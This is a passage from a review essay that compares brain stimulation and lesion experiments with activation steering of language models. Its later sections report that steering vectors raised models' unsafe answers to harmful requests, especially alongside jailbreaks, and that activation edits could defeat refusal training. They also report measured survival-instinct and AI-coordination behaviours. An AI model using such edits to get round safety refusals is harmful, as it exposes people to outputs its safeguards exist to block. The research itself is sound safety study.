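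Decision times fit the same account. When Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) let monkeys answer whenever they were ready, stimulating MT sped up choices for the preferred direction and slowed choices for the opposite one. This is what one would expect if the current adds to the evidence the monkey is gathering, but not if it triggers a response outright.

Newsome and colleagues concluded that the monkeys' judgements relied heavily on direction-selective neurons in MT, under the conditions of their experiments. Besides stimulation, they drew on lesions of MT, which had impaired the same judgements, and on recordings, which had shown that single neurons were sensitive enough to support them. Of 60 neurons, 76 per cent had a threshold within a factor of two of the monkey's own. The researchers noted that they had chosen a display to suit MT and tuned it to each site, so their results did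 not imply that most motion perception depends on the area.

Monkeys can report only a choice, but human patients can describe what they experience. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015) reviews these descriptions. Stimulating the primary visual cortex (V1) usually produces a spot of light, which one patient compared to a star. Sensations are harder to evoke in later visual areas, and they do not always match what the neurons there respond to. In one patient, stimulating a colour-selective site produced a blue-purple colour, and the site later turned out to respond most to that colour. Results from face-selective regions were mixed. In one study, stimulation at two-thirds of the sites either produced hallucinations of faces or disrupted the naming of familiar ones. In another, it produced either nothing or a plain spot of light.

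### Neurons that carry a signal the animal does not use

Stimulation had no significant effect at about half of Newsome's sites, even though the neurons there had a clear preferred direction. Part of the reason may be that most MT neurons are also selective for binocular disparity, which was irrelevant to the task. Binocular disparity is the small difference between the two eyes' views of an object, and it helps the brain judge depth. In *Perceptual "Read-Out" of Conjoined Direction and Disparity Maps in Extrastriate Area MT*, DeAngelis and Newsome (2004) measured this selectivity at 102 sites in three monkeys before running the usual experiment. All the sites had strong direction tuning, and the researchers showed the dots at a disparity to which the neurons responded well.

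In two of the monkeys, the current had less effect on judgements of direction at sites with higher disparity selectivity (correlations of −0.69 and −0.52). In one monkey, the current's effect was equivalent to that of 38.7 per cent of the dots at a weakly selective site, but was not significant at a strongly selective one. The third monkey showed no such relationship (correlation −0.03), and stimulation often affected its judgements at strongly selective sites.

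In 571 other recordings from MT, DeAngelis and Newsome found no significant correlation between the strength of disparity tuning and the strength of direction tuning. This suggests that the disparity-selective neurons were not just a poor source of information about direction. One of the first two monkeys later learned a depth task, and there the pattern reversed. Stimulating the strongly disparity-selective sites shifted its judgements of depth, while stimulating the others had little effect.

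Two clusters of neurons can carry similar information about direction while only one of them influences the decision, and which one does can differ between animals and between tasks. DeAngelis and Newsome attribute these differences to strategy. The third monkey seemed to draw on more of MT than the others did, and it was also better at the task, with an average threshold of 16.1 per cent of the dots, compared with 21.5 and 22.8 for the other two. Stimulation separated neurons that recordings of direction tuning would have grouped together, which is encouraging for anyone trying to establish what a system uses. However, findings from one animal may not apply to others.

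### Averaging in one area, winner-take-all in another

When a task allows only two answers, an experimenter can see that the current shifted a choice but not how it combined with the visual evidence. In *Linking neural population formatting to function*, Ruff, Markman and colleagues (2025) had two monkeys report the direction of moving dots by looking at any point on a ring. More accurate answers earned more juice. Colours marked stretches of the ring where the reward was larger or smaller, so the monkeys could earn more juice by combining what they saw with what each answer was worth.

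The researchers recorded from MT and from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in decisions and the expectation of reward. They could read both the motion and the rewards from either area's activity. In MT, information about motion and rewards varied along separate directions in the space of neural activity, but in prefrontal cortex it shared directions, so one pattern of activity could correspond to different motions depending on the rewards.

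Ruff and colleagues built an artificial neural network with one module resembling MT and another resembling prefrontal cortex, and used it to predict how stimulating each area would affect monkeys' choices. The monkeys' choices matched the predictions. When MT was stimulated, a monkey reported a direction between the motion of the dots and the preferred direction of the stimulated site, whereas with prefrontal stimulation it reported either one or the other, never a direction in between.

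Suppose the dots move at 90° and the stimulated neurons prefer 0°. If the subject averages the two directions equally, it reports 45° on every trial. If it instead reports each direction on half the trials, the mean report is also 45°. Comparing mean reports would not reveal this difference, and a task with only two answers would have shown a shift towards the stimulated direction in both areas.

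Rewards also changed the effect of stimulation. In prefrontal cortex, the current had much more influence when the answers with larger rewards lay near the site's preferred direction, while in MT this alignment made little difference. However, Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues found in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* that stimulating MT shifted choices less when a larger reward was available for good performance. The averaging in MT also depended partly on the task. When Ruff and colleagues removed the difference in reward between answers, they occasionally saw choices follow one direction instead of the average in MT as well, provided the two directions were more than 150° apart.

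### Where the current goes

Newsome and colleagues chose 10 microamperes because an older experiment had found that this much current directly activates neurons only within about 85 micrometres of the electrode. They admitted that the real distribution of activated neurons was uncertain. They had measured preferred directions only along the electrode's path, and did not know the preferred directions of neurons 50 micrometres to either side.

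In 2009, researchers in Clay Reid's laboratory used optical imaging to see which neurons respond to an electric current. Harvard Medical School's *Scientists Get First Close Look at Stimulated Brain* reports that they found a sparse scatter of active cells, some of them far from the electrode even at the lowest currents. Stronger currents activated more cells in the gaps, although the researchers had reason to expect a small ball of active neurons that would grow with the current. Moving the electrode tip by 10 micrometres, less than the width of a neuron, activated about as many cells as before, but entirely different ones. The current probably excites axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, where they pass the tip. Mark Histed, one of the researchers, compared the tissue to a box of unwound yo-yos. A pencil pushed into the box touches a few strings, and the yo-yos attached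 to them could be anywhere.

*Stoney vs Histed*, a computer simulation of a column of cortex, reconciles the older experiment with the imaging. As the current rises, the region in which it sets off signals grows, as the older experiment suggested. The cell bodies that respond stay within a volume of roughly constant size, but more of the cells in that volume respond, as the imaging suggested.

Stimulation also silences neurons. Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023), in *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, implanted electrode grids about 3.6 millimetres across in the motor cortex of three monkeys, and sent single pulses through one electrode while recording from the rest. A pulse could make neurons fire anywhere on the grid, though most reliably within a millimetre of the source. Inhibition usually followed, lasting up to 150 milliseconds, and it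 was no shorter at distant sites than at near ones. Whether a neuron fired also depended on how active it had been before the pulse. The MT experiments used 200 pulses a second, while Yun and colleagues tested steady rates of at most 20, so their figures do not apply directly to those experiments. But the results suggest that microstimulation does not simply add a fixed amount of activity at one place.

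The behavioural result in MT still holds despite the scatter, because stimulating sites 250 micrometres apart produced opposite biases, so the overall effect followed the local column. But the scatter weakens the claim that the neurons at the electrode tip were responsible. Newsome and colleagues mentioned a possible explanation for the selectivity. Columns in V1 connect to distant columns with the same preference, and if MT is wired similarly, spreading activity might stay largely among neurons tuned to the same direction. The current would then have activated a circuit for that direction, with the target column as one part of it.

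### Turning a cogwheel or moving its atoms

Even if the current reached only the intended cells, it could make them fire in a combination that never occurs naturally. Jazayeri and Afraz (2017), in *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code*, imagine a Martian trying to understand a clock with a tool that can move any atom in it. Moving atoms one by one would teach the Martian very little about how the clock works. The Martian would learn more by turning a whole cogwheel, which moves all its atoms together and keeps their relative positions fixed.

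The way neurons' activities vary together in a brain corresponds to the cogwheel's shape. Each pattern of activity can be represented as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The patterns that occur while an animal performs a task fill only a small part of this space, which Jazayeri and Afraz call the intrinsic manifold. For instance, if two neurons always fire at equal rates, their manifold is a diagonal line through points such as (5, 5) and (15, 15). Raising both rates by 10 moves the pair from (5, 5) to (15, 15), so the perturbation stays on the manifold. Raising only the first neuron's rate gives (15, 5), a pattern the brain does not produce in that task.

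Even an on-manifold perturbation of the chosen neurons puts the brain as a whole into an unusual state, because their activity no longer has its usual relation to the activity of the other neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz regard this as unavoidable. Turning one cogwheel of a clock by hand also breaks its usual relation to the rest of the clock, but doing so shows what the wheel drives.

The distinction matters most when a perturbation does not change behaviour. If the perturbation stayed on the manifold, either the neurons' activity only correlates with the behaviour or the experimenter needs to control more neurons. If it left the manifold, there is a third possibility, that the neurons do control the behaviour but the current did not reproduce the activity through which they control it. Jazayeri and Afraz count such off-manifold failures among the least informative results. An off-manifold success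 can be informative, since it suggests that the unnatural part of the pattern did not matter for the behaviour.

Random stimulation will nearly always push activity off the manifold. For a flat manifold of d dimensions in a space of N neurons, on average a fraction d/N of a random push's squared length lies along the manifold. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 neurons, that is 1 per cent, or about a tenth of the push's length. MT is unusually well suited to stimulation because the neurons in a column share a preferred direction. Their activity rises and falls together, so a crude current that excites the whole column produces activity fairly close to a natural pattern. Elsewhere, the results can be strange. When researchers stimulated single colour receptors in the human eye, on a finer scale than the eye naturally encounters, people reported some colours they had never seen before.

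Jazayeri and Afraz warn that an experiment supports causal conclusions only about the variable that the experimenter randomised. Suppose a researcher uses light to randomly control the activity of neurons that run from area A to area B, and both B's activity and the animal's behaviour change. The researcher can conclude that the activity of those neurons affects both B and behaviour. The relation between B and behaviour is still only a correlation, because the neurons from A might have changed the behaviour by some other route.

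In the MT experiments, the randomised variable was, strictly, the current. The experiments show beyond reasonable doubt that the current biased the monkeys' choices, but it is a well-supported inference that it did so through the firing of direction-selective neurons. Jazayeri and Afraz accept that such claims come in "shades of gray", depending on how closely the experimenter controls the variable in question. With a language model, the control is exact because the researcher knows every number in the edit. However, the same restriction applies to the edit's later effects. If adding a vector at layer 10 changes both an activation at layer 20 and the model's answer, the experiment has not shown that the activation at layer 20 caused the change in the answer.

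### How much the controls answer

Defenders of stimulation can reply that relying on recording alone is worse. Cicmil and Krug point out that neurons in the visual cortex respond consistently to certain mismatched pairs of images, one for each eye, that give no coherent impression of depth. A researcher who only recorded from these neurons might wrongly conclude that their signal contributes to seeing depth. Testing whether it does requires intervening, and Cicmil and Krug consider electrical stimulation the most powerful tool for this.

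The controls also answer more of the criticism than the current's messy physical effects around the electrode might suggest. In MT, researchers used each site's tuning to predict, before they switched on the current, which way choices should move. Moving the dots out of the receptive field should have abolished the effect, and it largely did. Ruff and colleagues also increased the current's influence relative to the visual evidence by making fewer of the dots move together. MT stimulation then shifted reports further towards the site's preferred direction, and prefrontal stimulation made reports of that direction more frequent. An accidental effect on arousal or on the eye muscles would have to produce this whole pattern to explain the results.

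Jazayeri and Afraz describe an experiment on rats that were judging sounds. Disturbing the auditory cortex as a whole made the rats less accurate. Stimulating only the neurons that run from there to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, biased the rats' decisions in the direction that the neurons' preferred sound frequencies predicted. The neurons' tuning could explain only the second effect. A comparable steering experiment would use a direction's readings on ordinary prompts to predict which responses should change when the direction is added, and where in the text adding it should have no effect.

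### Memories that light can switch on

Even with good controls, a stimulation experiment cannot show that an animal needs the stimulated cells. The dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, is a clear example. Stimulating cells there can bring back memories, but silencing cells there often leaves memory retrieval intact. For these experiments, researchers breed mice in which genes that switch on in active neurons tag the cells that were active while the animal learned something. They can make the tagged cells respond to light.

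According to *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, shining light on the 4 to 6 per cent of dentate gyrus cells that were active during learning makes the animal behave as if it remembered the experience. Activating most of the region at once instead impairs both learning and retrieval. Stimulating more cells therefore does not make the test stronger, and a researcher who tried only the broader stimulation would have concluded that the region could not bring a memory back.

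Silencing the whole dentate gyrus usually impairs new learning but not retrieval. However, silencing only the 6 to 9 per cent of its cells that were active during learning impairs retrieval, while silencing a similar number of randomly chosen active cells does not. It seems paradoxical that silencing a few cells impairs retrieval more than silencing all of them. The review points to differences in how many cells the experimenters silenced, when and for how long, and notes that other brain areas can take over a function when one is disabled. It recommends asking under what conditions the dentate gyrus is necessary for retrieval.

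## Adding a direction to a language model's activations

Activation addition avoids brain stimulation's problem of stray current but shares its other weaknesses. An added vector can change much more than the behaviour of interest, and it can put a model into a state that never arises in ordinary use.

### Contrastive activation addition

Many later studies build on contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) developed in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. An earlier technique took its vector from a single pair of prompts and did not work consistently, so they used hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Subtracting the second prompt's activations at that letter from the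 first's cancels most of what the question contributes. The researchers then added the average difference, times a chosen multiplier, at every token after the user's prompt.

They tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, a family of models from Meta. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions not used to build the vector.

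| Behaviour | Multiplier −1 | No steering | Multiplier +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

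Adding the vector increased six of the seven behaviours. Sycophancy fell slightly, although the same method made the models' open-ended answers more sycophantic, as rated by GPT-4. The size of the effect varied a good deal, even though the researchers had scaled the vectors to the same length. If adding a vector never turned an answer away from the behaviour it was meant to increase, Pearl's probability of sufficiency is (0.83 − 0.57)/(1 − 0.57) = 0.60 for corrigibility, but only (0.39 − 0.22)/(1 − 0.22) = 0.22 for coordinating with other AIs.

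Steering seemed to do little harm to the model's capabilities. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. But Panickssery and colleagues had kept the multipliers small, because larger ones made the text visibly worse.

### Which traits respond, and at what dose

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built vectors for 50 behaviours, from punctuation habits and personality traits to deception and impersonations of Marie Curie. They added each vector at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, using coefficients from 1 to 20 to vary the strength. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 on expression of the trait, coherence and relevance to the question.

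For most behaviours, the trait score rose with the coefficient, peaked at a low or moderate value and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest coefficients. Across all trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 when the researchers prompted a model to adopt the trait. Relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. The steering averages probably include many trials where the coefficient was too high, so a well-chosen coefficient would do less damage.

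Over the rising part of such a curve, adding more of the vector produces more of the trait, so the vectors pass Anderson and Sternberg's test for an instructive factor. The falling part is much weaker evidence about the direction, because a model that can no longer write a coherent answer cannot express a trait either. An experimenter who tried only a high coefficient might wrongly conclude that the vector had nothing to do with the behaviour.

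The same coefficient can also be a different dose on different prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the amount added does not depend on how much of the behaviour is already present. In the three-number example, adding 5 raises a reading of 2 to 7, which is typical of refused prompts, but raises a reading that is already 7 to 12. A curve averaged over prompts therefore mixes moderate doses with excessive ones.

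Steering matched or slightly beat prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception and power-seeking (71.3 against 69.4). It did far worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1) and for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift a disposition but cannot supply the facts needed to impersonate someone. However, stock characters reached higher peaks than personality traits when they varied the coefficient, which is not entirely consistent with this explanation. They steered only one model at one layer, and other traits might respond better at another layer or in another model.

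Whether addition works at all can depend on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied a model's final step, which converts a vector into next-token probabilities, to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the correct token was the most probable. Across 24 concepts, a concept's highest score at any layer predicted how far steering could shift the answer, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Information can be present many layers before the final step can read it. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, a trained network could read the next item of a sequence such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" from layer 5 with 91 per cent accuracy. The model's own final step got none right before layer 18, and steering at layer 13 had almost no effect.

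A failed addition is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature or does not use it. Success is also easier to interpret as control, since it depends partly on how directly the vector pushes towards particular words. However, Billa tested mainly one-token answers, and steering at middle layers works well for refusal, so alignment with the output cannot be the whole explanation.

### Comparisons with random and unrelated directions

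Any edit of the same size might have changed the behaviour, so researchers usually run an equal-norm control, which is an edit of the same length in a random or unrelated direction.

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, ran a version of this test by rotating activations instead of adding to them. They chose a plane containing the refusal direction and rotated each activation's component in that plane to a chosen angle. As they varied the angle through a full circle, models went from refusing harmful requests to complying and back to refusing. When they used a plane spanned by two random directions, refusals barely changed in five of six models. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 3B, refusals changed erratically, and many answers were incoherent or irrelevant.

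The random rotations may have had little effect partly because they were small, which makes the comparison less even than it looks. A rotation preserves the activation's length, but how much it changes the activation depends on how much of the activation lies in the plane. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, a random plane contains on average 2/3,584 of a vector's squared length, or about 2.4 per cent of its length. The refusal plane probably contains more, because it comes from directions along which activations differ strongly.

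Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test in a study of risk-taking, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They steered four open models of seven or eight billion parameters while the models played two gambling games. In one, the player decides how many cards to turn over before a losing card ends the round. In the other, the player decides how far to pump up a balloon that may burst. For each model, they also added eight random vectors, matched in length, layer and dose. They measured every effect in standard deviations of the random vectors' effects and counted only those more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

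Vectors derived from the model's own earlier choices passed in all 16 combinations of method, model and game, with a median effect of 42.1 standard deviations, which a general disturbance cannot explain. Vectors derived from written instructions, such as an instruction to take maximum risks and flip as many cards as possible, passed in 11 of 16.

But an instruction to flip many cards is about large quantities as well as risk, and a vector that only favours large numbers would look like risk-taking in both games. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built twelve further directions for quantities, task wording, answer format and similar cues, and removed them from the steering vectors. The instruction vectors kept only 32 per cent of their effect on choices, too little to pass the random-vector test, while the vectors derived from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent. The random vectors had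 shown that an arbitrary direction would not produce the same effect, but only removing the related directions showed that the instruction vectors worked mostly through something other than risk.

### Side effects on safety behaviour

A vector that outperforms every control may still change behaviours the experiment wasn't designed to test. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) built contrastive vectors for traits with no obvious link to refusal, such as self-awareness, openness and coordinating with other AIs. They added these vectors to six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave an unsafe answer to 100 harmful requests.

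Steering raised that rate by as much as 57 percentage points and lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. Without an attempt to trick the model, the change was usually under 15 points, but steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised unsafe answers from 4 to 42 per cent. Adding a simple jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round safety training) raised them to 80 per cent.

The meanings of the traits did little to explain the pattern, but overlap with the refusal direction predicted it well. Suppose a steering vector has length 10 and a cosine similarity of −0.3 with the refusal direction. Adding it to a token's activation lowers the component along the refusal direction by 3, whatever trait the vector was meant to steer. Under one of the jailbreaks, the correlation between this similarity and the change in unsafe answers was between −0.92 and −0.95 in the five larger models.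 The smallest model showed no such relation.

Li and colleagues then removed the refusal component from the vectors before adding them. The side effect should have vanished if the overlap were the whole cause, but its average size fell by only 11 to 25 per cent, depending on the model. They suggest that refusal may depend on more than one direction, or that later layers may rebuild the removed component.

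A follow-up, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), searched automatically for a better direction to remove. The search favoured directions whose removal made the steered model refuse harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones or losing the intended effect of steering. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer, averaged across several kinds of jailbreak and three steered traits.

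| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

The experiment shows that two vectors can have much the same effect on a trait and very different effects on safety. Li and Kasneci also conclude that a separable component of the vector causes the harm, but their results in the two Qwen models suggest a slightly different reading. The revised vectors made these models safer than they were without steering, so the vectors must have done more than stop interfering with refusal. The search allowed this because it rewarded refusals beyond the model's normal level.

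Side effects like these also make the intended effect harder to interpret. A sycophancy vector that also weakens refusal could make a model more agreeable through either effect, and an agreeableness score would not distinguish them. A company that only wants to control the model can measure safety again after steering, but a researcher who wants to know what the model uses has to work out which of the vector's effects produced the behaviour.

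### Different directions for words and deeds

The earlier finding that changing a steering vector can leave its effect unchanged already counted against the idea of a single true direction. The risk-taking experiments go further, because Kocielnik and colleagues built their vectors in nine ways from four kinds of material: task instructions, the model's own choices, descriptions of risk-loving people, and broad personality profiles that never mention risk. They tested each vector on the two games and on two questionnaires that psychologists use with people.

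Vectors from the descriptions and profiles changed what the models reported about themselves in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their choices in none. Vectors from the models' own choices had large effects on the games and weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. A model could therefore describe itself as a risk-taker without changing how it played. Adding the vectors at greater strength did not close this gap between self-reports and choices.

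The two sets of directions were nearly at right angles. Removing the self-report directions from the vectors that moved choices left those vectors with 92 to 97 per cent of their effect. When the researchers removed the own-choice directions from the instruction vectors, and vice versa, each kept about 92 per cent of its effect. So at least two separable directions could each change choices, although quantity cues accounted for much of one of them.

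Neither is an obvious candidate for the model's "risk" feature. The own-choice vectors kept only 7 per cent of their effect when the researchers moved them from one game to the other, which suggests that they carry something closer to a policy for one particular game. They kept only 40 per cent of their effect on choices when the researchers deleted the other directions from the model's activations at every layer, and not just from the added vector. Vectors that start out separate may therefore still depend on some of the same later processing.

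Researchers do not know which of these directions a model relies on when nobody is steering it. Each could be redundant, like A and B in the OR circuit, or unused, like Z. The evidence that adding them can control behaviour is much clearer. Adding a choice vector and a self-report vector together moved the model's choices and its self-reports in the same direction in 91 per cent of cases. When the sign of the self-report vector was reversed, they moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent of cases. Anyone who checked the effect of steering by asking the model about itself could therefore be badly misled.

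### States that no prompt produces

A language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it can receive only a finite number of prompts, which produce a finite set of activations in a continuous space. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, for a model trained from random starting parameters, adding a vector to one of these activations has zero probability of exactly matching another. This holds for difference-of-means vectors as well as random ones. Even a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely fails to match at the next.

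The theorem is less damaging to steering than it may sound, because it concerns exact equality. Even a vector a billion times shorter than the ones researchers use would miss the isolated points. To study mechanism, researchers need to know whether a steered activation is close enough to a natural one for the later layers to process both in the same way. Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of such approximate matches to future work, but some of their experiments provide relevant evidence.

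They took models of about a billion parameters or fewer and searched the whole vocabulary, one position at a time, for tokens that would reproduce a given activation. The search recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but on steered activations it failed at the first token, where even the closest match was some distance from the steered activation. When they accepted the closest token at each position, the result was usually the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer. The vector had not moved the model's activations towards those of another prompt of the same length.

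A longer prompt might do better, so they also put up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, as it did when they steered it against refusal. Yet its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. This supports Shih and colleagues' point that the same output can come from different computations. Raw distance is a crude measure, though, because dozens of extra examples change an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal.

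For safety testing, the finding weakens a suggestion by Panickssery and colleagues that if steering easily triggers a behaviour, the behaviour may also occur in deployment. Mishra and colleagues describe a version of Llama 3 8B that researchers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests, even when its answer had to begin with the word "Here", which made the standard model comply with 93 per cent. Steering made the specially trained version comply with 91 per cent. An attacker who can edit activations could exploit that weakness, but one who can only type prompts might not.

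This makes it harder to infer that the model normally uses the direction, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that adding the direction controls the model's behaviour. A success can still be informative about use, as it can when stimulating a brain produces activity outside its normal patterns.

### How an added vector reaches the output

Tracing what the rest of the model does with a steering vector can help narrow the gap between showing that the vector controls behaviour and showing that the model uses it. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effects of a refusal vector in three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They added the vector to make the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracted it to make them answer harmful ones.

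An attention head computes scores that determine how much it attends to each earlier token, and it copies transformed information, known as values, from those tokens. A steering vector could act by changing where heads attend or what they copy. To separate these effects, before each new token Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering and stored all its attention scores. They then ran it with steering but used the stored scores, so that every head attended where it would have without steering.

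Freezing the scores weakened steering by an average of 8.83 percentage points, whereas freezing the values weakened it by 64. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, subtracting the vector led the model to answer 80 per cent of harmful requests. It still answered 74 per cent with frozen scores, but only 6 per cent with frozen values. The vector also acts through the MLPs. Hiding it from their inputs, while leaving it in the residual stream, weakened steering by about 45 points.

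A short calculation helps explain why attention scores matter so little. Let aᵢⱼ be the weight that a head at token i gives to token j, and let W be the matrix that transforms what it copies. The weights for each token i add up to 1. If the researcher adds the same vector s at every token, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the head's output becomes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ W(xⱼ + s) = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Wxⱼ + Ws

The extra term Ws is the same wherever the head attends, so each head turns the steering vector into another fixed vector and adds it to the residual stream, regardless of the prompt. When Cheng and colleagues converted these fixed vectors into words, one head in Gemma 2 2B consistently gave synonyms of "forbidden".

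About 10 per cent of the connections between the models' parts were enough to recover 85 per cent of the steering effect, while random sets twice that size recovered less than 10 per cent. In the two smaller models, the researchers also trained refusal vectors by two other methods. These vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with the difference-of-means vector, but worked through largely the same connections. Different vectors for one behaviour may therefore act through a shared pathway, at least for refusal and when researchers add them at the same layer.

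A shared pathway is more likely than any single vector to be something the model uses. But the experiment traced the difference between steered and unsteered runs, so it identified the connections that transmit the added vector's effect. In an ordinary refusal, the model must first identify the request in the prompt, whereas the added vector is the same whatever the prompt contains. The vector may take effect after that step and bypass it entirely. Researchers would have to trace refusals that the model produces without steering to see whether they depend on the same connections.

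## Lesion and inactivation experiments on brains

To find out whether a behaviour depends on certain neurons, researchers have to remove or silence them. In animals, they can destroy a region by sucking out the tissue or injecting a toxin, or inactivate it temporarily with cold, light or a drug. A common drug is muscimol, which activates the receptors for an inhibitory transmitter and stops nearby neurons from firing.

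Lesioning or inactivating a brain region does not reliably show whether the region takes part in a behaviour. In well-studied brains, behaviours have failed after the loss of regions that do not perform them and survived the loss of regions that do play a part.

### Deficits that come from somewhere else

The simplest way for a lesion to mislead researchers is by damaging more than its target. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, review the case of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes. Monkeys whose orbitofrontal cortex was removed by suction struggled with reversal learning, in which the animal has to adjust when the rewarded object changes. When other researchers killed the neurons there with a toxin that spares passing nerve fibres, the monkeys could still do reversal learning. Cutting those fibres by removing a small strip of tissue brought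 the deficit back. The fibres connect other regions, and the orbitofrontal neurons that researchers had thought responsible for reversal learning were not needed for it.

More selective tools can solve that problem, but inactivating only the target region can still disturb other regions that receive signals from it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already shown that rats keep this skill after losing their motor cortex, the region usually associated with controlling movement. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) shows two of these rats making the same idiosyncratic movements before and after the operation.

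Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, on the side that controls the preferred paw. They estimated that the drug reached much less tissue than the earlier lesions had destroyed, but the paw movements still became disorganised and the rats' success rate dropped sharply. Two rats that received larger doses made only a few single presses and earned no rewards.

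According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the comparison with lesions began by accident. Bence Ölveczky, who led the work, damaged part of one rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug, and decided to destroy the damaged part completely. Ten days later the rat pressed the lever as well as ever. It had not practised in between, so it could hardly have relearned the task with another part of its brain.

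Stimulation was also misleading. In five other rats, the researchers used light to activate the motor cortex at the moment of the first press. Pulses of 50 milliseconds or one second disrupted the sequence, although neither made a resting rat move. Stimulation and inactivation therefore both disrupted a skill that rats can perform without the motor cortex.

At the time, nobody had worked out which circuits run the lever-pressing skill, so Otchy and colleagues turned to zebra finches, whose song circuits were well mapped. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another, HVC, which sets the timing of the song. The researchers destroyed Nif in five birds, which sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. They injected muscimol into Nif in five others. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults without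 an HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because injecting it closer to HVC had no effect.

The researchers destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC, to see what happened in the first hours after a lesion. The lesion was nearly complete in 4 of 11 birds. In these four, HVC's background activity collapsed and then recovered over several hours. The birds started singing again after 1.3 hours on average. Some of the early songs were badly degraded, but by the second day both the song and HVC's activity during singing had reliably returned to their old form. The more of Nif the current had destroyed, the more HVC's activity had changed (correlations of −0.91 and −0.87 on two measures), which suggests that the loss of Nif's input caused the disturbance.

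One possible explanation for HVC's recovery comes from a simulation of HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next. Without Nif's input, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, and the chain slowed or stopped early. When the simulated neurons adjusted their thresholds to restore their usual activity, the chain ran normally again. Real birds' songs also slowed and broke off early after the lesion, then recovered, although other mechanisms could produce the same pattern.

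In this case the deficit was an off-target effect. When input from Nif fell below a certain level, HVC could not work for a few hours. The effect may require a fairly long or complete loss of input, since *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* reports that 200-millisecond flashes of light acting on Nif's fibres in HVC did not change the songs of four birds.

### Instructive and permissive roles

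Otchy and colleagues describe Nif's role in adult song as permissive. Anderson and Sternberg distinguish permissive factors from instructive ones by asking whether more of the factor produces more of the effect. Neuroscientists instead distinguish them by the information a region supplies. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2023) uses definitions in which an instructive region provides essential information that the brain uses to compute the behaviour. A permissive region provides no such information, but the behaviour fails if the region is suddenly silenced, for example because another region depends on it to stay excitable.

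Recovery after a lesion does not settle which role a region had. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022), in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, note that some researchers treat recovery as the hallmark of a permissive region, but that other circuits might also take over from an instructive one. Quintana and colleagues designed a test in three stages to separate these explanations:

1. Silence the region briefly, on randomly chosen trials, to see whether behaviour suffers.
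2. Silence it throughout every session, to see whether behaviour recovers.
3. Return to brief silencing.

If the region was only permissive and other regions have adjusted to its absence, briefly silencing it in the third stage should no longer cause a deficit. If the deficit returns, the region probably supplies information that the animal uses whenever it is available.

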